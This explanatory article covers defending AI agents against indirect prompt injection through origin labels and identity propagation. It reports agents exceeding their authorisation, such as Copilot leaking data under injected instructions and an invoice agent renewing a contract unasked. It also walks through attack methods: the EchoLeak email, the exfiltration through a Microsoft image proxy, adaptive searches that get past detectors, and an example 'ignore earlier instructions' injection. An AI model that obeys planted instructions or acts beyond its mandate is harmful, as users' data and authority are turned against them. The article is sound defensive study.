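# Blocking AI agent actions by the origin of the request

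## Agents, permissions and the origin of a request

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs tool calls to carry out a task. A tool call is the model's request to run a function, such as searching a mailbox or sending an email, with arguments the model chooses. Agents usually act with the permissions of the person they work for, and they also read web pages, documents and messages that other people wrote. Blocking by origin is one way to secure an agent. Code outside the model records where each proposed action came from and refuses any action with the wrong origin, regardless of how the text behind it is worded.

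Much of the reasoning comes from work on operating systems in the 1970s and 1980s. Agents add a language model, which takes in instructions and data through the same channel.

### The agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the cycle that such agents run. The application around the model keeps a conversation history, a list of messages that each carry the role of their producer: the developer's system message, the user, the model or a tool. One task goes like this:

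1. The user's message, with the task in it, joins the history after the system message.
2. The application turns the whole history into a single string and passes it to the model, together with a description of the available tools.
3. The model produces either a final answer or a structured request for a tool call.
4. If the model requests a tool call, the application runs the tool and adds the result to the history.
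5. The application queries the model again with the longer history, and so on until a final answer comes out.

The application, not the model, runs every action and can block it, so step 4 is the natural place for a check. The weak point is step 2, where the user's instructions and the text that tools have fetched end up in one string.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed how to exploit this and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions planted in content the agent reads rather than given by its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer or the model, only a way to put text where the agent will find it. This is easy with an email assistant because anyone can send it an email.

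### One mailbox, two requests

Costa and colleagues give an example of the problem. A user, here called Alice, asks her AI assistant to summarise her recent mail on a project and send the summary to her manager. The assistant has one tool for reading mail and another for sending it. Her mailbox holds several messages from colleagues and one from a stranger, who tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

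The model requests the project mail, and the application fetches it. The history now contains the stranger's sentence a few lines below Alice's request. If the model follows the stranger's sentence, its next tool call will be a request to send Alice's top message to the outside address.

An ordinary permission check tests whether an account may perform an operation on a resource. The call uses Alice's account, and Alice may read her own mail and send mail, so the check allows it, correctly under its rules. A delegated token, which carries Alice's identity through the agent to the mail service, only further confirms that the agent is working for Alice, which was not in question.

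### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers there had given the compiler a licence to write files in its system directory so that it could log statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had its licence and let it write over the billing records.

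Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's permissions, and could not mark which one it was using for a given write. He rejected the obvious fixes. Making the compiler refuse every file in another directory would block users with good reasons to send output there. Forbidding the billing file by name would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, including any added later. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a resource and authorise its use. A user who wanted output in the billing file would then need the right to write there.

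Alice's agent differs slightly from Hardy's deputy because all of its authority comes from Alice. The stranger supplies only the choice of action and the destination. The fault is much the same, since one person's authority still serves another person's purpose. The obvious repair, a ban on mail to outside addresses, also fails for Hardy's reason, since Alice may well have clients and the ban would stop her mail to them. A capability would help if Alice could grant a right narrow enough for the task, such as sending one message to her manager. It helps less when the agent has to work out from the mail itself whom to write to.

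### Biba's integrity rule

Hardy's story is about authority. The other half of the older theory is about data, and it comes from Kenneth Biba, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba gave an integrity level, *il*, to every subject *s* (a running program) and every object *o* (a store of data). His strict integrity policy restricts reading and writing:

- *s* may read *o* only if *il(s)* ≤ *il(o)*.
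- *s* may modify *o* only if *il(o)* ≤ *il(s)*.

A further rule lets a program invoke only programs at its own level or below. Invocation is the closest thing in the scheme to a tool call. Together, the reading and writing rules ensure that information passed from object to object, through any number of programs, never reaches a higher level than it started from. Low-trust data therefore cannot alter high-trust objects, even through a program that is not malicious.

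Taken literally, the strict policy would forbid a trusted agent to read the stranger's email at all, which is no use to someone who wants her mail summarised. Biba also described a looser variant, the low-water mark policy. Here a program may read anything, but each time it reads, its own level drops to the lower of the two:

*il′(s)* = min(*il(s)*, *il(o)*)

Alice's agent starts out trusted, becomes untrusted when it reads the stranger's email, and from then on cannot use any tool that requires trust. This blocks the attack, but the summary for her manager fails too. Biba knew about this problem and wrote that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lose access to objects it needs and regain it only by restarting. An agent whose job is to read email would lose access this way most days.

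His remarks on ordinary permissions also apply here. He could not use access control lists, which name the users who may access each object, to say anything precise about indirect modification. To guard against it, he argued, a system needs to know at every access the ultimate source of the information and the path it took. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks and described how it relates to information-flow integrity.

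### Two chains

Provenance is the record of the sources behind a piece of data or a proposed action. For an agent, it consists of two chains. The user-to-agent chain records who delegated the task, to which agent and with what permissions. The agent-to-data chain records what the agent read, what could have influenced its action and where data would go. Here are both chains for the call Alice wanted and the call the stranger wanted.

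| | Summary to the manager | Top message to the outside address |
|---|---|---|
| **User-to-agent chain** | | |
| Who delegated the task | Alice | Alice |
| To which agent | Her mail assistant | Her mail assistant |
| With what permissions | Read her mail, send as her | Read her mail, send as her |
| **Agent-to-data chain** | | |
| What the agent had read | Project mail and the stranger's email | Project mail and the stranger's email |
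| Where the destination came from | Alice's request | The stranger's email |
| What would leave the mailbox | A summary of project mail | Alice's top message |
| Who would receive it | Her manager | An outsider |

The user-to-agent chain and what the agent had read are identical in both columns. A check that uses only the chain therefore cannot distinguish the two calls. A system that records only "this run has touched untrusted text" must also treat them alike, as the low-water mark policy does. The columns differ in the recipient and in where the destination came from, so whether Alice's summary is sent depends on how detailed the system's record is.

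Systems usually store the agent-to-data chain as labels. An integrity label marks data as coming from a trusted or an untrusted source, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, puts both labels on everything the agent reads. A rule that checks only who may read the data would be enough to stop the message to the outside address. But Costa and colleagues point out that such a rule only limits the effect of an injection, since untrusted text can still influence which call the agent makes. An injected call that sends data to someone entitled to read it would pass.

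A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction between influence and support in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers trace what agents do. Blocking by origin depends on influence, as in the definition, but nobody can yet trace influence precisely through a language model. For their basic design, Costa and colleagues make the cautious assumption that everything in the model's input may have influenced everything in its output.

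Work on identity has mostly been separate from work on prompt injection, but NIST (2026), the US standards institute, asked for comments on both in one request, which listed controls against prompt injection alongside the identification, authorization and auditing of agents.

### What blocking regardless of phrasing means

A policy engine is code outside the model that allows a tool call, blocks it or refers it to a person. It has to examine consequential actions, meaning tool calls that change something or send data out. Its blocking is independent of phrasing if the verdict is a function of these inputs and nothing else:

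verdict = *f*(user, agent, tool, destination, labels)

The wording of the source is not an input to *f*. Suppose the stranger writes the email twice, once as a blunt command and once as a polite note from the IT department, and both versions lead the model to propose the same call. The user, agent, tool and destination are the same, and so are the labels, because they depend on where the email came from. So *f* must return the same verdict. This also applies to the disguises that Greshake and colleagues list, such as encoded instructions or instructions inside an image. A detector that reads the text doesn't guarantee this, because its input changes with the wording.

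Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article on putting these ideas into products, names the conditions: an attacker cannot manipulate the labels, and the policy engine is independent of the model's judgement. Both are easy to break by accident. If a system has a model read an email and estimate whether the sender seems trustworthy, the email's wording can affect the label and therefore the verdict. The sender can also influence the label if it depends on a display name they typed. Even a verdict that doesn't vary with wording may be wrong. If an attacker writes from a colleague's hijacked account and the system labels that account's mail as trusted, the request passes however it is worded.

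Even when the origin labels are reliable, an injection's wording can change which call the model proposes. A clumsy injection may have no effect, while a clever one may lead the model to propose a calendar invitation, a bank transfer or a message to an unexpected colleague. The policy engine allows or blocks each proposed call based on its origin, but if the policy has a gap, the attacker can keep rewriting the injection until the model proposes a call that the policy wrongly allows.

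The wording of untrusted text can also change the content of permitted arguments. Suppose the policy lets the agent send the summary because Alice's request specified both the tool and the recipient. The summary's text still comes from the mail, including the stranger's. If the stranger wrote that the project is running a month late, Alice's manager may read that in the summary. A stricter policy could keep untrusted text out of the message body, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside mail.

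Costa and colleagues note that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted, for instance by misreading what the user wanted. An origin check does not block a tool call that results from such a mistake.

### AgentDojo and its two measures

Any comparison of designs has to count both the attacks that succeed and the useful work that is lost. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that counts both. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, and the 2024 version has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal and plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated environment to see, for example, whether money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model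 as the judge because a good injection might fool it too.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and the benchmark measures it with and without attacks. Neither figure means much alone, because an engine that blocked every consequential action would push the attack success rate close to zero but would also stop Alice from sending email through her agent.

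Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple defence in which GPT-4o picks the tools it will need before it reads any outside data. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It cannot help when the user's own task needs the same tools as the attack, which is true of 17% of the security cases. This applies to Alice's request because she asked for a summary by email, so the sending tool is on the list before the stranger's text arrives.

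In the same experiments, the success of an injection against an undefended agent depended heavily on its wording. A generic injection succeeded in 45.8% of cases against GPT-4o. When the text addressed the model as Claude, the rate fell to 23.7%, and using the wrong name for the user had about the same effect. Choosing the best of four phrasings for each case raised success by 10% over the strongest single phrasing. A low attack success rate for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop others, unless the defence works without reading the text.

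The models in those tests are long out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it as having over 900 combinations of user task and attack. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a model that screens tool calls before they run, reports both measures on it and also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer workflows. AgentDyn includes helpful instructions from third parties, and a rule that treats all outside text as untrusted is likely to prevent useful work on tasks that contain them.

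## An email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending an employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The stranger who wrote to Alice needed her assistant to have a tool for sending mail, but Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*. Instead, the data left while the browser was displaying an answer.

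### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), written for Aim Labs, describes the attack. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches her mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and puts the relevant passages into the model's prompt. Outsiders cannot query Copilot, but they can send her an email. "Zero-click" means that she doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though she does have to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email.

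Ravia's team had to make Copilot likely to retrieve the email. Search software of this kind often represents each passage as a point in a space, with passages of similar meaning close together, so a short email will match only a few questions. The team wrote a very long one, expecting the software to cut it into chunks. They presented each chunk as a guide to a different office topic, such as onboarding or leave, and put the same instructions in each. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

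The instructions told the model to pick the most sensitive item in its context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. That item could come from the chat history or any file Copilot had just fetched. In the first version of the attack, the address was a link that the employee had to click. The second version used an image, which a browser requests as soon as it displays the page. The request carries the full address, including the stolen text.

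The attack had to get past five controls.

| Control | What it examined | Why the attack passed |
|---|---|---|
| Access permissions | Whether the employee may read the files | She may, and Copilot was working for her |
| Injection classifier | The email's wording | The instructions read like a request to a human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link redaction | Links and images in Copilot's answer | It caught the usual Markdown notation for a web address but missed a rarer one |
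| Content Security Policy | The host that would supply the image | The host was Microsoft's own, and it fetched the attacker's address on request |
| Source references | Which documents to credit for the answer | The email asked its reader not to mention it, and Copilot left it out |

A Content Security Policy, sent with a web page, lists the hosts from which the browser may load content. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, but several Microsoft services were. The team first found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address for the browser, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams service that did the same without an invitation. The policy applied only to the first server that received the request, not to where that server sent it next.

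The mail system had recorded that the email came from outside. According to Ravia, none of the five controls compared that origin with the internal data in the answer. He calls the general fault an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares the email to a low-privilege program that gets a privileged one to open files for it, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem.

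### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The repair took five months. According to Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss, Microsoft attempted a fix in April and then found more problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft's advisory followed on 11 June. It lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited but does not describe the repair (reproduced in exploitDog, 2025, *CVE-2025-32711*). Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public accounts and ran no experiments, say that Copilot now strips the rarer kind of link and embedded images from incoming external content. They also mention reports of new options to keep external messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts.

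Aim did not know of any affected customers either. Customers would have had little chance of noticing an attack, since Copilot did not cite the email and the browser contacted only a Microsoft host. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), although both records describe an attack that needs no privileges and no user action.

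Copilot had leaked data in a similar way before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link for the user to click. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) listed "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences, and Cyber Security News reports that the methods Microsoft blocks include image injection and malicious links. Such blocking depends on recognising the method, and EchoLeak used a known method in a notation that the filter missed. Google chose a broader rule for Gemini. According to a statement quoted by the security company Checkmarx, Gemini does not render images from external addresses.

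### Detectors under adaptive attack

Of the five controls, only the injection classifier was designed to detect the attack when the email arrived. Ravia says it was easy to evade because there was too little realistic training data. More data would only partly solve this, because ordinary business mail often asks people to find a document, include some details or leave something out, and a stranger's request can use the same words as a manager's.

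*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output), repeatedly rewording the attacks and adapting them to each defence. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

Four of the 12 defenses were detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe. The team tested these with an automated search on 80 AgentDojo cases. One language model wrote candidate injections, the test system ran them against the defended agent, and a second model scored each result from 1 to 10. The first model then used a selection of past attempts and their scores to write new ones, for up to 800 queries per case. The attacker also received the detector's verdict and confidence score. The table compares this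 search with AgentDojo's standard fixed injection.

| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Utility, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% | 77% |
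| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% | 61% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on Gemini and would have looked perfect in an ordinary evaluation. Under search it let 71% of attacks succeed, and it cost the agent nearly half its utility. PromptGuard cost almost nothing but also stopped almost nothing. Nor did the detectors make the attacker work much harder. On Gemini, the median number of queries before a first success was 13 with no defence and between 21 and 46 with a detector. (The attack figures for Protect AI exclude some cases in which the detector had redacted the very secret the attacker wanted.)

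Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. One injection that got past a detector was a short note presenting the attacker's action as a company record-keeping policy, much as Aim disguised its email as office business.

These rates may overstate the danger to a company whose attacker cannot see the detector's scores. But hiding the scores gives limited protection if the attacker can study the product in advance, and Gruss told Goldman that his team had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. Newer models may well give different rates, since the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even undefended, and the search succeeded less often against it than against Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expected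 a larger budget to raise the rate against GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

Work from 2026 adds little independent confirmation. A practitioner at the security company Sophos writes in SC Media that adaptive attacks still succeed reliably, but cites the same experiments. According to the same article, Google found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure doesn't measure how many of the attempts would get past a detector.

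Telling the model where text came from is not enough either. Reddy and Gujral recommend wrapping external mail in tags and instructing the model not to obey anything inside them. Spotlighting, one of Microsoft's defences, is similar. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded in 99% of cases against Spotlighting, compared with 100% with no defence. The tags record the origin correctly, but the attacker's wording can still influence whether the model obeys the text inside them. Nasr and colleagues did not test designs that fix the sequence of actions before the agent reads any outside text, because their attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful.

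### Labelling an email by its sender

For an origin rule to work on mail, every message needs an integrity label that its author cannot choose, which rules out the display name. Mail servers have three better checks:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain publish the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server compares the sending machine with that list.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature that covers the body and selected headers. The receiver verifies it with a key that the signing domain publishes.
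- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these results to the address the reader sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line.

All three authenticate a domain, and a pass does not show that the sender is honest. EchoLeak worked from any sender's address, so an attacker could have registered a domain, configured it properly and passed every check. The label therefore also needs the organisation's boundary. If *D* is the set of domains the organisation controls, a simple rule for a message *m* is:

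label(*m*) = trusted if *m* is authenticated and domain(*m*) ∈ *D*; otherwise untrusted

Mail between two accounts on the same system may never cross the internet, and in that case the server can rely on the sender's login. For other mail, the labelling code should use the receiving server's own authentication results, because an attacker can forge a header claiming that a message passed. A delivered message may still have failed authentication, since a domain's DMARC policy can ask receivers to report failures without rejecting the mail.

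### The same attack under an origin rule

Under this rule, the EchoLeak email is untrusted from the moment it arrives. Suppose an employee asks about a project and Copilot retrieves the email along with two internal files. The context label combines the labels of everything the model has read in the run, so it becomes untrusted and restricts the model's output to people allowed to read all the retrieved material. The answer inherits both restrictions under label propagation, the rule that derived data is at least as restricted as its sources. The employee may read the files, so Copilot can show her the text of the answer. Her access to the files doesn't settle whether Copilot may display the image, because displaying it would send data to a server.

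A policy engine that checked only tool calls would not have blocked this leak, because Copilot made no call to send anything. The engine also has to treat rendering as a consequential action whose destination is the host in the address. It has to treat links the same way, as the one-click version shows. Microsoft's article on information-flow control similarly suggests treating links to hosts outside an approved list as public channels.

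That suggestion would not have stopped EchoLeak if the approved list had included the Teams host, because the engine would have allowed the request, just as the Content Security Policy did. A list of approved hosts is safe only if none of them will forward a request to an address the attacker chooses. An integrity rule that bars untrusted text from influencing any outgoing request does not depend on such a list. Under that rule, the engine blocks the image whatever host its URL points to and however the email is phrased.

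This would also remove some useful content, such as a link from a client's email that an employee asks for. The engine could make an exception for an address copied exactly from the email, since the model has added no internal data to it. The exception would leave a narrow gap, because an attacker could supply many addresses and have the model reveal information by which one it chooses.

Reddy and Gujral would put a check earlier, at retrieval. By default, Copilot would answer only from internal sources, and it would include outside mail only when the user explicitly asked for it. They say that EchoLeak then "fails by design", but their table of defences, which is theoretical, marks this measure as failing against the final zero-click leak. Both can be true if the table means that an injection that does get into the context can still send data out through a channel that remains open. The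 restriction would be a serious drawback for anyone whose job is to compare a client's email with internal plans.

A check in the browser cannot catch every leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent collect inbox data and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and the report was not evidence of a public campaign against victims. In 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in Claude's web-fetching tool, even though Willison had admired its design for protecting against such leaks. An engine on the provider's side has to check page fetches as well as rendered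 content.

### Hijacked accounts, forwards and quotations

Mail from a colleague's hijacked account gets a trusted label because the login is real and the domain is internal, so an integrity rule would let the image through. A confidentiality rule could still block it, because the attacker's server is not among the permitted readers, but only if the engine identifies the true destination and the policy applies the rule in trusted contexts too. Microsoft's article includes a sample policy for Teams messages that allows any message from a trusted context, even when some members of the channel are not permitted to read its content. A company could label all mail untrusted, including mail from colleagues, and trust only what the user types. Mail from hijacked accounts would then no longer be trusted, but the agent could no longer act on a manager's emailed request on its own.

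Forwarding can give a message the wrong trust label. When a server automatically forwards an outside message, SPF often fails because the forwarding server is not on the original domain's list. The DKIM signature survives if the signed parts are unchanged, but a mailing list that adds a footer will usually break it. An internal message forwarded this way may be labeled untrusted, which makes the agent less useful but is safe. It is dangerous when a colleague presses "forward" on the EchoLeak email, because her account sends a new message that passes every check, and the attacker's text gets a trusted label.

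Label propagation fixes this if the mail system records which stored message she forwarded. The outside text keeps its untrusted label, and her own covering note can be trusted. Forwarding the message should not count as endorsement, which means deliberately choosing to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated use. She may have forwarded it to ask whether it was a scam.

Quoted text is harder to label because one message then contains text from several people. A reply usually includes the earlier thread, and a mail system could match those passages against stored messages and label each part separately. It can't rely on quotation marks or indentation, because the sender controls them. If a colleague pastes two sentences from an outside email into a new message, the match may fail, and the sentences will then get her label. A more cautious system would mark a whole thread untrusted once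 an outsider has written in it. This would still miss text pasted outside the thread, and it would restrict the agent in most conversations with clients and suppliers.

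## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore passes the user's identity through the agent

Labels on incoming mail belong to the agent-to-data chain. The user-to-agent chain is easier to build because companies already identify their staff at login and have permission systems. They still need to pass the employee's identity through the agent to the systems that hold the data.

In August 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, published a detailed way to do this on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a company whose Sales and Finance employees share one agent but aren't allowed to see each other's records. The method is meant to stop an attacker who takes over the agent, through an injection or a bug, from using it to fetch data that the employee couldn't fetch herself.

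### From login to the agent

Suppose a Sales employee asks the agent for the fourth-quarter sales pipeline.

1. She logs in through Amazon Cognito, an identity provider. A small function looks up her department and adds it to two tokens, which Cognito signs. Each token is a short list of claims about her, and anyone who alters a claim breaks the signature.
2. The chat application sends her question and both tokens to AgentCore Runtime, which hosts the agent. The access token gets her request to the agent, and the agent will need the ID token for the database.
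3. Runtime checks the access token's signature, expiry time and issuer, and checks that her department is Sales or Finance. If a check fails, it rejects the request before any of the agent's code runs.
4. Runtime obtains a further token that binds her identity to the agent's, and starts the agent.

These checks keep out everyone else in the company but don't separate Sales from Finance, since both may use the agent. The systems holding the data have to separate them.

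| Data source | What the agent presents | What limits the result | Can faulty agent code remove the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB, a database | Temporary credentials tagged with her department | Amazon's permission system | No |
| Bedrock knowledge base, a searchable set of documents | The agent's own credentials and a department filter | The filter that the agent's code adds | Yes |
| Salesforce | A token that Salesforce issued for her | Salesforce's sharing rules | No |

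The agent's own account has no access to the DynamoDB table. To read it, the agent must send the employee's ID token to an Amazon service, which verifies the token and returns credentials for her department that are valid for 15 minutes. If an injection leads the model to request Finance's records, the permission system denies the call, so the agent never receives records it would have to filter out.

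AWS acknowledges that the knowledge base is the weak point. Each document has a department tag, and the agent's code filters each search to the employee's department. Amazon's permission system cannot inspect that filter. In the sample code, the filter's value comes from the employee's token, so a prompt injection that only changes what the model searches for cannot alter it. But a bug in the code, or an attacker who can run code inside the agent, could remove the filter and expose both departments' documents.

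For stricter isolation, AWS suggests a separate knowledge base for each department, with permissions on each. But one agent serves both departments, so its own account would need access to both knowledge bases. Separating them would help only if the agent accessed them with credentials limited to the user's permissions, as it does with DynamoDB.

For Salesforce, the agent requests a token in the employee's name from AgentCore's identity service, which keeps the application's secret hidden from the agent. The sample query then requests ten sales opportunities without specifying a department, and Salesforce leaves out any that the employee isn't allowed to see. Later that month, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) announced similar per-user limits on access to what agents store between conversations.

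### Service accounts and delegated access

The general mechanism doesn't depend on Amazon's products. A trusted service signs a statement of who the user is, the systems along the way verify it, and the system holding the data applies her permissions. The agent carries the statement but cannot alter it. Its effective rights are the overlap of two sets:

agent's effective rights = user's rights ∩ rights granted to the agent

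In the DynamoDB case, the employee has rights to Sales records and the agent's role allows only reading, so the agent can read Sales records but can't change anything.

The alternative is a service account, which belongs to the agent and has broad access. Requests from all employees then reach the database under the same name, and the agent's code has to work out what each employee may see. AWS considers this suitable for data that the whole organisation shares. It also describes a method in which the user approves access to each service in a browser, but that doesn't work well for background tasks because the user has to be present.

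Delegated access has a drawback too. A Sales employee may want to know whether a customer has paid before she renews the contract. An agent with a service account could tell her, but an agent with delegated access can't, because payment records belong to Finance.

### Token exchange and the "act" claim

The Salesforce step uses a standard usually called RFC 8693. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines it for OAuth, a widely used framework for giving programs limited access to accounts. A program sends an authorisation server a subject token, which represents the user, and can specify the service it wants to call. It may add an actor token, which represents whoever will act for the user. The server checks the tokens and issues a new one, often with narrower rights and a short life, which is one minute in one example.

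The new token may identify only the user, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The service receiving it cannot tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, the token identifies both. A delegated token for Alice's mail assistant could contain these claims:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "mail-assistant" },
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send"
}
```

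Here "sub" is the person whose rights are in use, "act" is the agent using them, "aud" is the service that should accept the token, and "scope" lists the permitted operations. The mail service can now have separate rules for Alice and the assistant. For example, it might let Alice delete mail but block the assistant from doing so. It can also log which of them acted.

AWS's Salesforce configuration sends no actor token, and Jones and colleagues state that delegation is impossible without one. The exchange is therefore impersonation by the standard's definition, although AWS calls it "on-behalf-of". Salesforce should still know which registered application requested the token, because the application authenticates itself. But AgentCore's internal token binds the user to a particular agent, and this configuration does not pass that link to Salesforce as an "act" claim.

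When one agent hands work to another, the new token can nest one "act" claim inside another, with the current agent outermost. The nested claims identify earlier agents, which would help an origin check, but Jones and colleagues let services use them only as information, not in access decisions. A mail service that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a request because an untrustworthy agent handled it two steps earlier.

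After a token exchange, revoking the user's original token may leave the new one working until it expires, which is one reason to keep token lifetimes short.

### Work at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 8693, is working on several of these gaps. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) is its most advanced proposal. The working group has reached consensus on the latest draft, dated 30 July 2026, but still has to complete a write-up. It plans to submit the draft to the IETF's steering group in December.

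A transaction token is a signed record of one transaction inside an organisation's own systems, and it normally lasts minutes or less. It identifies the user or program behind the transaction, the component that requested the token and the purpose. It can also fix details that later services need, such as the order to buy 100 Microsoft shares in the draft's example. Every service must pass the token on unchanged, so if a compromised component alters the order, a later service can detect the change.

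*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the main proposal for agents' own identities, written by people at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. It treats an agent as an ordinary running program that needs exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials. The language model must have no access to those credentials, since an injection could cause it to reveal them. An IETF working group on program identity has adopted the proposal, and by 9 September 2026 a group draft had replaced the version by Kasselman and colleagues. The July version was informational and combined existing standards instead of defining a new protocol.

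Several individual proposals deal with chains of agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats for preserving and checking a chain. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would update the agent's details at each handover and leave the original identity claims unchanged. Because these are still proposals, companies that build such chains today have to settle many of the details themselves.

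### Alice's mailbox again

Even a correctly signed delegated token does not block the call prompted by the stranger's email, because that call has the same user, agent and permissions as the call for the summary Alice wanted. The EchoLeak attack also took only data that the employee was allowed to read.

Delegated identity reduces the loss because an injection in the Sales agent cannot collect Finance's records from DynamoDB. AWS writes that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries", which is a fair description of the boundaries between employees, except in the knowledge base. However, the attacker can still take anything the employee can access if the agent has a way to send it out.

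OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example that involves no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI argues that a valid credential does not establish which actions the user authorised. It recommends creating a token for each task, bound to the agent and to whoever started the task, and exchanging that token for narrower credentials as the work proceeds.

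A transaction token could hold such limits. If a trusted component created one from Alice's request, with her manager fixed as the recipient, the mail service could compare it with the proposed call and refuse the outside address. But if the agent asks for the token after reading the stranger's email, it may supply the stranger's address as the recipient, and the signature will then protect that address from alteration. Some component also has to translate "send the summary to my manager" into an exact permission, and the draft by Kasselman and colleagues doesn't cover that step.

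Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on September 2026 guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS's security staff and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In addition to identity checks, they want a policy engine to refuse every tool call that no rule allows, judging each call by what it touches and what could go wrong. As reported, those criteria don't include where the request came from, so a rule that lets Alice's assistant send mail could let the stranger's message through.

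Rittenhouse and Johnson also advise against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. Alice's assistant has all three. Removing any of them would help against the stranger, but Alice could no longer include internal material, have outside mail summarised or send the result to a client, depending on which was removed.

### Runs that no user asked for

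Alice started the agent with a request, but companies also set agents to start when an email arrives or a customer opens a ticket. Nobody logs in, so there is no user token to pass along. In AWS's example, Runtime would reject such a run because it lacks a department claim, and the agent would have no ID token to exchange for database credentials. This is safe, but a company that wants the agent to answer its support mail will have to give it some other identity.

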